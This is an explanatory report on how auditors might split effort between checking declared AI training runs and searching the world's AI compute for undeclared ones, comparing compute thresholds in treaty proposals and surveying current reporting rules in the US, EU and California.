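# Dividing audit effort between declared AI training runs and the rest of the world's AI compute

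## What there is to audit

An audit of AI training checks whether developers follow the rules a government or treaty sets for building AI models. The rules might require a developer to report a large training run, get approval before starting one, or test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Auditors can examine the runs that developers declare, and they can monitor the far larger stock of computing power on which someone could train a model without declaring it. Staff and money used for one task are not available for the other.

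### Chips, clusters and FLOP

These models are neural networks, which consist of very many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the model performs its task well, and each step takes a very large number of additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Computer scientists measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

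Developers train large models on specialised AI chips. To add up different chips, researchers usually convert them into equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. The conversion depends on the precision of the numbers the chips process. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI computing, uses 8-bit speed in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but only about half as many, close to 1,000 trillion (10^15), on the 16-bit numbers more common in training. The calculations below use the 16-bit speed.

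A single chip would take thousands of years to complete a large training run, so developers link thousands of chips into a cluster with a fast network and train the model on all of them for weeks or months. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. The natural unit of capacity is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour, whether busy or idle. For example, 1,000 chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day.

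Those chip-hours go to several kinds of work. In pre-training, a new model learns from a huge body of text or images, usually by predicting what comes next. Post-training then shapes the model with smaller amounts of chosen material, or with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Inference is running a model to produce answers. A model under reinforcement learning also spends much of its time producing answers, so on the chips this training looks a good deal like inference. The amount of compute used for post-training varies enormously. For OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI could only estimate that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying models.

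### The size of one large run

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that rules often use as a threshold, would take one chip 10^11 seconds at 10^15 FLOP per second. That is about 1.16 million chip-days, or about 3,200 chip-years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in 116 days and a cluster of 100,000 in 12. The run would use less than 0.02% of the computation that the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 could do in a year at full speed.

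No cluster runs at full speed, though. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips in pre-training deliver 15% to 35% of their rated speed. That raises the requirement to 3.3 to 7.7 million chip-days, still no more than about 0.1% of the world's yearly capacity. The range is realistic for a big commercial model. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s over 90 to 165 days, or 3.6 to 16.5 million chip-days.

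Even if an auditor accounted for 99.9% of the world's AI chip-hours, the rest would be enough for one or two runs of 10^26 FLOP. This somewhat overstates the danger, because a violator would have to bring the missing chips together in fast clusters, which would make the violator visible.

### Why large runs leave traces

An H100 and its share of the surrounding server draw about 1,275 watts, according to Epoch AI. That is about what an average American home uses, judging by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which equates 1.9 gigawatts with 1.5 million homes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s therefore needs as much electricity as a small town, along with cooling equipment. Somebody has to buy the chips from one of the few firms that make them, and researchers, technicians and suppliers all learn something about the site. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*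 (2023), an early and detailed design for monitoring AI chips, starts from this footprint. It reasons that those able to train at such a scale are mostly sizeable companies and state operators, which regulators can find and which can cope with regulation.

The traces reveal that computing power exists, but much less about its purpose. Shavit points out that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. He compares this to uranium, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on their configuration and how long they run. Governments responded to that ambiguity in 1970 with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency the job of inspecting.

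Training AI takes chips, electricity, data and algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND and other institutions, argues for counting chips because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little physical space that inspectors would have to intrude much further to track them.

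Chip-counting can miss small runs, however, because they need few chips, some of them ordinary consumer hardware. People can also copy a finished model's weights without leaving any sign. Shavit accepts both gaps because closing them would mean surveillance of personal computers. He also notes that developers already own hundreds of thousands of older chips without the security features his scheme requires, and governments may never locate some of them. These unmonitored chips set a lower limit on the size of run that an auditor can hope to detect.

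### Two settings

An auditor's powers depend heavily on whom it audits. In what Shavit calls domestic oversight, a government checks companies within its own borders. It can demand their records, much as financial regulators do, and fine or prosecute violators. In international oversight, the auditor is another government or an international body, and the operator may be a state that has its own AI projects or shields its companies. The auditor sees only what the parties have agreed to show. States have accepted such inspections before. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was observing the same limits.

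In both settings, Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A state can be such an adversary, with far greater resources than a company, including hackers and influence over suppliers. Baker and colleagues therefore ask that international methods hold up even against states determined to conceal a violation. An operator might also refuse to cooperate. A domestic regulator can punish refusal directly. For treaties, Baker and colleagues suggest following nuclear non-proliferation practice, which treats refusal as a sign of a real violation.

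Domestic authorities and international inspectors can also use the same tool for different purposes. Under the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), domestic authorities interview people to follow chip supply and data-centre construction, while international inspectors hold fewer interviews, mainly to spot-check what the domestic authorities have reported. Whistleblowers matter more to the international inspectors, who have hardly any other way to learn what insiders know.

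Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle to auditing some things than others. A report on how a developer used its chips can contain the model weights and training code, which are the developer's most valuable property. A report on who owns which chips and where they are is much less sensitive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

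### Four checks

Baker and colleagues divide the whole problem according to the ways in which an operator could break a rule. They assume that organisations must declare both the large clusters they own and the large uses they make of them. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, or the work such chips can do over several months. Chips spread over many sites count as one cluster if a single party controls them. The auditor then has four things to verify:

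- **Accurate reports.** The operator really did the training, inference or other work that it declared. A false report about how a model came into being fails here.
- **Required properties.** The declared work obeys the rules. An operator might report its training data honestly although the data include prohibited biological sequences, or openly release a model without approval and hope that nobody notices.
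- **Full accounting.** The declared clusters did no large amount of undeclared work on the side.
- **No hidden clusters.** Nobody has a large cluster that is missing from the declarations, either inside a known data centre or at a site of its own.

Auditing declared runs means checking that reports are accurate and that the runs have the required properties. Monitoring the wider base of chips means accounting for them fully and searching for hidden clusters. These checks are logically complete, because if all declared large uses comply and no undeclared ones exist, then every large use complies. In practice, each check gives only a degree of confidence.

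Later work has taken up the scheme, often one part at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor records a digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre, and the operator must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The method supports accurate reporting and full accounting, but hidden clusters are entirely outside the paper's scope.

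*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem differently. It treats everything that happens in monitored facilities as one problem and splits the search for unmonitored capacity into keeping newly made chips from going missing and finding existing chips that are already hidden. This helps an auditor allocate a budget because it separates a continuing task at the factories from a search that, if the factory controls work, falls mainly at the start of an agreement. Baker and colleagues' version is more useful for deciding what to do inside a data centre, where three of their four checks apply. Koopmanschap and Barten also sorted the measures in eight existing proposals and found that more of the attention had gone to monitored facilities than to new or hidden chips.

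### How much computing goes to final training runs

The final training run, which produces the model a developer releases, is a small part of what a leading developer does with its chips. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and about $1.8 billion on inference for its own products. The final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to March 2025 cost around $500 million, or 9.6% of the research total, by Denain and Wu's calculation. The rest of the research spending went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released.

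These figures are rough. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread part of its research costs. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern in the accounts that two Chinese developers published for their stock-market listings. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, with wide margins of error on both. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

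More recent figures for the leading American developers do not separate final training runs from experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 66% of its $8.95 billion compute bill on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving customers, according to calculations from its stock-market filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Final runs do not necessarily grow with the research budget. GPT-5 used less compute for final training than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

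Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five largest developers had under half of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose that half of their share went to research, and a tenth of that to final runs, as at OpenAI. By this rough estimate, their final runs used at most 2% or 3% of the world's AI chip-hours. Some of their experiments would also be large enough to need declaring, so the declared portion could be much larger. Full accounting and the search for hidden clusters would still have to cover most of the world's AI computing.

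The experiments are also legitimate, numerous and untidy, which makes a developer's research cluster a plausible place for an undeclared run to pass unnoticed. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns from the leading developers what works could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. A violator may therefore need few experiments of its own, and its total compute may be closer to that of the final run than to that of all the research behind the original model.

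### Why an auditor has to divide its effort

An inspector who spends a month retracing one declared run cannot spend that month counting chips in a warehouse. Baker and colleagues note that an auditor can carry out the checks in parallel, which saves time but not labour. A covert adversary will choose the route on which discovery is least likely, so the auditor cannot just put its people wherever violations are most common, as it could if operators broke rules at random. Baker and colleagues conclude that the whole regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check is.

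Suppose, hypothetically, that an auditor would catch a false report 90% of the time, undeclared work in a known cluster 60% of the time, and a hidden cluster 20% of the time. A violator who knows these rates would build the hidden cluster and have a 20% chance of being caught. Adding inspectors for declared runs might raise the detection rate for false reports to 99%, but the violator's chance of being caught would stay at 20%. If the same inspectors could instead raise the detection rate for hidden clusters to 40%, they would double the violator's chance of being caught.

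The argument assumes that a violator can take any route equally well. A hidden cluster is expensive and slow to build, and Baker and colleagues accept that such drawbacks could push an operator towards a riskier but cheaper violation, such as a false report about a cluster it already has. Some violators also won't plan their violations. Shavit expects offenders to include negligent companies as well as criminals and rival governments, and a negligent company will mostly go wrong in its open work, where only an audit of declared runs will find the fault. In any case, an auditor that abandoned those audits would make false reporting the least-watched route.

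An operator can also combine routes, for example by doing part of a forbidden run as undeclared work in a known data centre and the rest in a hidden one, with each part too small to count as large. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin against this, such as setting the limit for each check at half the rule's overall limit. But each check must then detect violations half the size, which are harder to tell from statistical noise.

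## Setting the size at which a training run is audited closely

Students, hospitals and hobbyists train too many small AI models for auditors to follow them all, so regulators and treaty drafters choose a size above which a run deserves attention. That size affects both halves of the audit budget, because it determines how many declared runs an auditor has to check and how small an undeclared cluster must be before the auditor can ignore it.

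### Three kinds of threshold

A run threshold applies to the total FLOP that go into a model. A developer can estimate the total beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the schedule, so an auditor can step in before the model exists.

Two proposals with the same threshold can catch different models because they count computation differently. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) counts all computation that could have affected the finished model, including data preparation and any later training. If a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the large model's training counts as well. Trial models that people looked at and discarded do not count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a training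 run more narrowly, as the process that adjusts a model's weights. Suppose a developer spends 10^23 FLOP training a small model on the answers of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The small model counts as more than 10^26 FLOP under Aguirre's rule, but apparently as only 10^23 under MIRI's definition.

MIRI's draft treaty does close another loophole, in which a developer could train on 8-bit numbers and claim that these lower-precision operations should count for less. The treaty counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

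A post-training threshold limits further training of models that already exist. According to MIRI's draft treaty, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they can try to stop people from improving the models much further. The treaty therefore bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models, and counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

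A cluster threshold is an amount of hardware, measured in FLOP per second or H100-equivalents, so it gives an inspector something physical to look for. Chips under one roof normally count as one cluster. MIRI's draft also counts chips in different places as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task. It limits the cluster's total memory as well, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over several small groups of chips.

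### The figures in four proposals

Most proposals that give their own figures set two thresholds for training runs, a lower one for supervision and a higher one for prohibition. Aguirre argues that a ban should have a precise definition that inspectors can check, whereas powerful systems that society wants to allow raise many borderline questions that a capable institution needs to settle.

The lower threshold also gives the treaty's technical staff information about training methods. Under MIRI's draft, a developer whose run falls between the two thresholds must report it beforehand and may use only training methods from an approved list. The staff can test the resulting models. If models of a given size perform better than expected, the staff learn that someone has found better methods, and they can propose lower thresholds.

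Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found thresholds in only four. The table below starts from their comparison and corrects it where the original texts differ. The figures for *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan for preventing superintelligence, come only from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The fourth proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), aims to enable governments to halt large training runs worldwide.

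| Proposal | Supervision of runs above | Ban on runs above | Post-training | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 FLOP (report and approval) | 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | Above 16 H100-equivalents, only in declared and monitored facilities |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence for changes that make a model more capable, whatever their FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
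| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP (registration) | 10^27 FLOP | Counts towards the model's total | Stricter checks from 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^25 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | No figure in the comparison | 10^20 FLOP per second, as an example |

The corrections matter to anyone who plans to copy a number. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban. But in their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an example of the figures cited in regulatory proposals, and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny, which is a much weaker commitment than a ban. The papers differ on this even though Koopmanschap is an author of both.

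In Aguirre's example of how governments could apply his plan, companies only have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP with a government agency, though Koopmanschap and Barten class this as a licensing threshold. The example also bars anyone from running a finished AI system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a limit on processing speed, but owning a cluster of that speed would not by itself break the rule.

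Three of the four proposals set the ban at 100 times the size at which supervision begins, so a developer who underestimates the size of a run by a factor of two or five will usually come under supervision long before breaking the ban. The proposals differ far more in where they put the two thresholds than in the gap between them. MIRI's ban starts at a tenth of the size at which Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would begin supervision.

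### How clusters limit runs

A run's total FLOP is the cluster's speed multiplied by its working time, so a cluster threshold also limits how large a run people can do without the auditor seeing it, unless they spend years on it.

A cluster at MIRI's threshold of sixteen H100s performs 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip. It would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7 days and the ban at 10^24 in about two years. MIRI gets almost the same result (7.3 days and two years) by assuming 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and chips that work half the time. It concludes that people could reach the reporting threshold on undeclared chips, but that reaching the ban would be impractical.

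The same calculation for the other proposals gives very different results:

| Proposal | Cluster just below the threshold | Time to reach the supervision threshold | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100s | 7 days | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 H100s | 3 years | 320 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 H100s | 116 days | 32 years |

Under Aguirre's figures, the owner of a cluster just small enough to escape the stricter checks could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under four months without registering it. As a second safeguard, his plan requires the firms responsible for the chips to report how much computing they have done in total, but an auditor would have to notice the run in those totals. The figures in *A Narrow Path* are more consistent with each other, since a run on an unlicensed cluster would take three years to reach the size that requires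 its own licence. However, inspectors would have to keep track of clusters of about 100 chips, which are much harder to find than clusters of 1,000.

All these times are for chips working at full speed. If the chips achieve only 15% to 35% of that speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, 16 H100s need three to seven weeks to reach 10^22 operations and six to thirteen years to reach 10^24.

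MIRI's thresholds are least consistent with each other for post-training. Sixteen H100s reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 72 days at full speed, or in seven to sixteen months at the lower speeds. Someone could therefore break the ban on improving an existing model with a cluster too small to need declaring. Cutting the cluster threshold to 8 H100-equivalents, which MIRI considers a possible later step, would only double these times.

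An auditor can also derive the cluster threshold from the run threshold. Suppose it wants to be sure that nobody can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than a year on unregistered chips. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so inspectors must track every cluster that can perform about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second or more, which is 320 H100s. The cluster threshold is proportional to the run threshold, so it would be 3,200 H100s for 10^26 FLOP and 32 for 10^24.

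These limits work only if the auditor can tell which chips work together. Large runs used to need very fast connections between chips, which kept a cluster in one place. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which widely separated chips trained a model about as well with a hundredth of the communication speed. If ten groups of 16 H100s worked on one run, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks instead of two years. Under MIRI's definition, the ten groups would count as one illegal cluster, but an inspector who found one group would see only a small, permitted set of chips.

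### How low to set the threshold

Ideally, a treaty would limit what an AI system can do. In a post explaining its figures, MIRI points out that developers learn a system's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. The number of FLOP a training run will use is known in advance, but nobody knows how many it takes to train a dangerous system.

Developers have scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small experiments that predict how much a model's errors will shrink as it gets bigger. MIRI argues that these cannot settle the question because they predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, and nobody can reliably translate that into what the model will be able to do. MIRI adds that the formulas assume training methods and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly.

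MIRI therefore argues for a cautious figure. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than some existing models used, such as China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI does not think the best models of 2025 were dangerous in the sense that concerns it, but it suspects they were close. It also expected a year or two to pass before any treaty took effect, and by then developers would need less compute for the same abilities.

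Arms control offers precedents for setting limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. In 1974 the Soviet Union and the United States limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and using a number spared them disputes over the meaning of words.

Enforcement is easier with a higher threshold, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI acknowledges this but chose to give it little weight. One reader objected in a comment on the post that the limits of enforcement should be central. If someone could train a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which is about 27 hours of work for one H100, no inspectors could prevent it, and governments would need another plan.

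The same objection applies at much larger sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. In a year, a cluster of that size could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, or 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 at Denain and Wu's speeds. A government that bans runs well below 10^26 therefore has to rely on chip records and informants, because satellites may miss clusters large enough to break the ban. States have sometimes exempted what they could not check. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

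MIRI's figures also face a political obstacle. According to the same discussion, the European Union's AI Act singles out models from 10^25 FLOP and California's law from 10^26, so MIRI's ban would cover models that neither law treats as especially risky. A threshold has no effect if legislators reject it, and governments can adopt a higher one sooner and lower it later, although that gives up some of the caution MIRI wanted.

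### Whether compute is the right measure

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) for using a run threshold as a first filter. The threshold picks out models that might be dangerous, and regulators then examine those models by other means, such as tests of their abilities. Heim and Koessler compare compute with several alternatives, including direct estimates of risk, tests of ability and the number of weights in a model. Compute has a practical advantage over most of them because a regulator can measure it early and an outsider can check it against the developer's chips. It is also somewhat related to what regulators care about. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a correspondence between training compute and performance, with occasional surprising leaps.

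Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor guide to risk, because the relationship between them is uncertain and changes quickly. Much evidence supports this. OpenAI released GPT-5 as a stronger model than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's final training run was smaller. The transformer design, invented in 2017 and used in current language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that MIRI's drafters cite. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from extra computing while they answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

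A threshold can also catch harmless models, so MIRI's draft treaty allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its technical body considers safe, even above the ban threshold.

Hooker's objection is weaker against a filter than against a ban. A filter only requires that most models below the threshold be safe to ignore. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the auditor has lost some weeks of work. A ban at a fixed number of FLOP depends much more on the number being right, because no later test can correct it. MIRI accepts that its ban is a bet that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods known when the treaty starts. It wants to restrict research on new methods so that the odds do not get worse.

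Compute filters can also miss small but dangerous models. A model trained only on biological data might need far less compute than a general chatbot and still help someone build a weapon. Heim and Koessler consider separate thresholds for particular fields, which would help if regulators know beforehand which fields to worry about. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have regulators lower a general threshold whenever tests showed that a model matched the best earlier performance with less compute. They admit that nobody has yet worked out which tests to use, and they recommend a large safety margin in the meantime. With these changes, compute is a serviceable way to choose where to look first, but an auditor who examined only runs above the threshold would still miss some dangerous models.

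### Regulating developers instead of models

A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recommends regulating large developers as companies and criticises rules for individual models. Its reasons are that a rule based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date, and that companies now build products from several models and other software, so the danger does not come from any single model.

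An auditor with authority over a whole company can ask about experiments, unreleased models and the firm's own use of AI, while one who looks only at final runs above a threshold sees a small part of the developer's research computing. Under company-wide auditing, a developer would also gain nothing by keeping each run just under a limit. The auditor would deal with perhaps a dozen companies, which it could get to know well over the years.

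Choosing audit targets by company requires the auditor to know in advance whom to watch. If a regulator listed every company that spends more than a billion dollars a year on AI research, the list would miss a newcomer that copied the leaders' discoveries cheaply, although a run threshold would catch it. Spending figures also tend to become available months after the work. In a treaty, the party that breaks the rules may be a government with a secret project, which is unlikely to register as a company.

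The two approaches work better together than alone. The list of companies determines whose records an auditor reads regularly, and the run threshold determines which runs the auditor examines in technical detail, whoever carries them out. Neither helps against a developer who declares nothing. In that case, only the cluster threshold gives inspectors something to look for.

### How many models an auditor would have to check

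Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, a little over two years after OpenAI released GPT-4, the first model known to have reached that size. That is about 13 a year. If a close audit took five people three months, 13 audits a year would need about 16 full-time inspectors. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI counted 50 to 100 models in mid-2025, would perhaps double or triple the number of inspectors, which a national regulator could still afford.

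*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Since there were 30 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, this means about 20 to 80 new ones each year, which on the same assumption would require about 25 to 100 inspectors. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models to check. The paper also considers a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. This would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which makes it easier to plan for, but it would gradually stop covering models as large as those that first caused concern.

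Outsiders cannot always tell which side of a threshold a model falls on. Epoch AI's assumptions about the chips and training time for GPT-4.5, combined with Denain and Wu's range of speeds, give a total between 5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so an outside auditor could not be sure that OpenAI had crossed 10^26. Developers have the exact figures, so a threshold works much better when the law requires them to report.

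These counts cover only models that developers have announced, but experiments can be just as large. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research computing other than final runs. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, that would have paid for at most 4,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP, 450 of 10^25 or 45 of 10^26. The real numbers must be much smaller, because most experiments are small and computing cost more in 2024 than in late 2025, when MIRI took its prices. Even so, if 5% of the money went to experiments of 10^24 FLOP, a single company would have over 200 of them to declare in a year at MIRI's price. An auditor who chooses a low threshold will have to read most reports quickly and retrace only a sample of the runs.

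## What developers, cloud providers and chip sellers must report today

A threshold is useful to an auditor only if a law requires someone to report what lies above it. As of early December 2026, the largest AI developers must report on their models and sellers of American chips must report some of what they ship abroad, but hardly anyone has to report what the chips in a data centre are being used for.

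### The American order that covered both runs and clusters

For a little over a year, the United States required reports on both large training runs and large computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second had to report its location and total computing power.

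That cluster threshold equals about 100,000 H100s. The owner of 50,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks without reporting the cluster, so for clusters below the threshold the government depended on developers to report their runs honestly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, proposed in September 2024 to turn these duties into a quarterly report. An earlier Commerce proposal, from January 2024, would have made American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models. Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

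Trump also dropped a third Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026.

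### Developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest duty to report a large run. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm across the whole EU market, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers assign their chips long in advance, so they usually know the total before training ends. The Commission decides whether to accept a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

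The provider must also test the model, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation, which includes the FLOP used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. The Commission's AI Office receives that documentation only on request.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can question a developer's FLOP figure, but these powers do not let them inspect the data centre where the model was trained. If a developer understated its total, officials would have to find the error in the developer's own records or in outside estimates, which for GPT-4.5 differ by up to a factor of ten.

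The Act generally applies to models that a provider puts on the EU market. A developer that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP, keeps it for internal use and sells nothing in Europe usually does not have to report it. The same is true of a foreign government's military project.

### Developers in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new model, a report on it. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties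 of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not require a developer to announce a training run in advance, report its FLOP count or identify the cluster. An auditor learns about the developer's precautions and accidents, but finds out about a run mainly when the developer releases the model. The law protects employees who report dangers, and they may be the only people outside management who know about an unreleased model.

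From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53, which leaves developers to describe for themselves how they use outside assessors. SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so an outside auditor can compare a developer's statements with its records each year.

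The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, no regulator can penalise a company for choosing a lenient auditor or for no longer using one.

### Exported chips and rented computing

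American rules on chips are stricter than those on models, but their purpose is to keep computing power from China. The newest, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It closes a gap that let Chinese companies go to other countries to rent the best American chips, which they cannot buy without a licence.

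Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

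A large amount means more than 12 million total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, based on its 8-bit speed, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At full speed, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in five months and 10^26 in a little over four years. At the lower speeds that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, 10^25 FLOP would take between 14 months and almost three years. The Commerce Department's cluster threshold therefore fits the EU's threshold for training runs quite well, though it applies only to certain customers.

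The count covers one data centre or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked sites as networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Capacity that a company rents from unconnected providers is apparently not added together. Splitting a run across such providers would make it slower and harder to organise, but each provider would see only its own part.

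The rule produces four kinds of information, and officials automatically receive only some of it:

- **Licence applications** go to BIS, which reviews them case by case. Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.
- **Customer checks** stay with the companies. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping.
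- **Monthly reports** cover chips sent to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Other buyers in these five countries, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, need a licence. The exporter has to name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.
- **Exemption filings** come from suppliers whose restricted customers will use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

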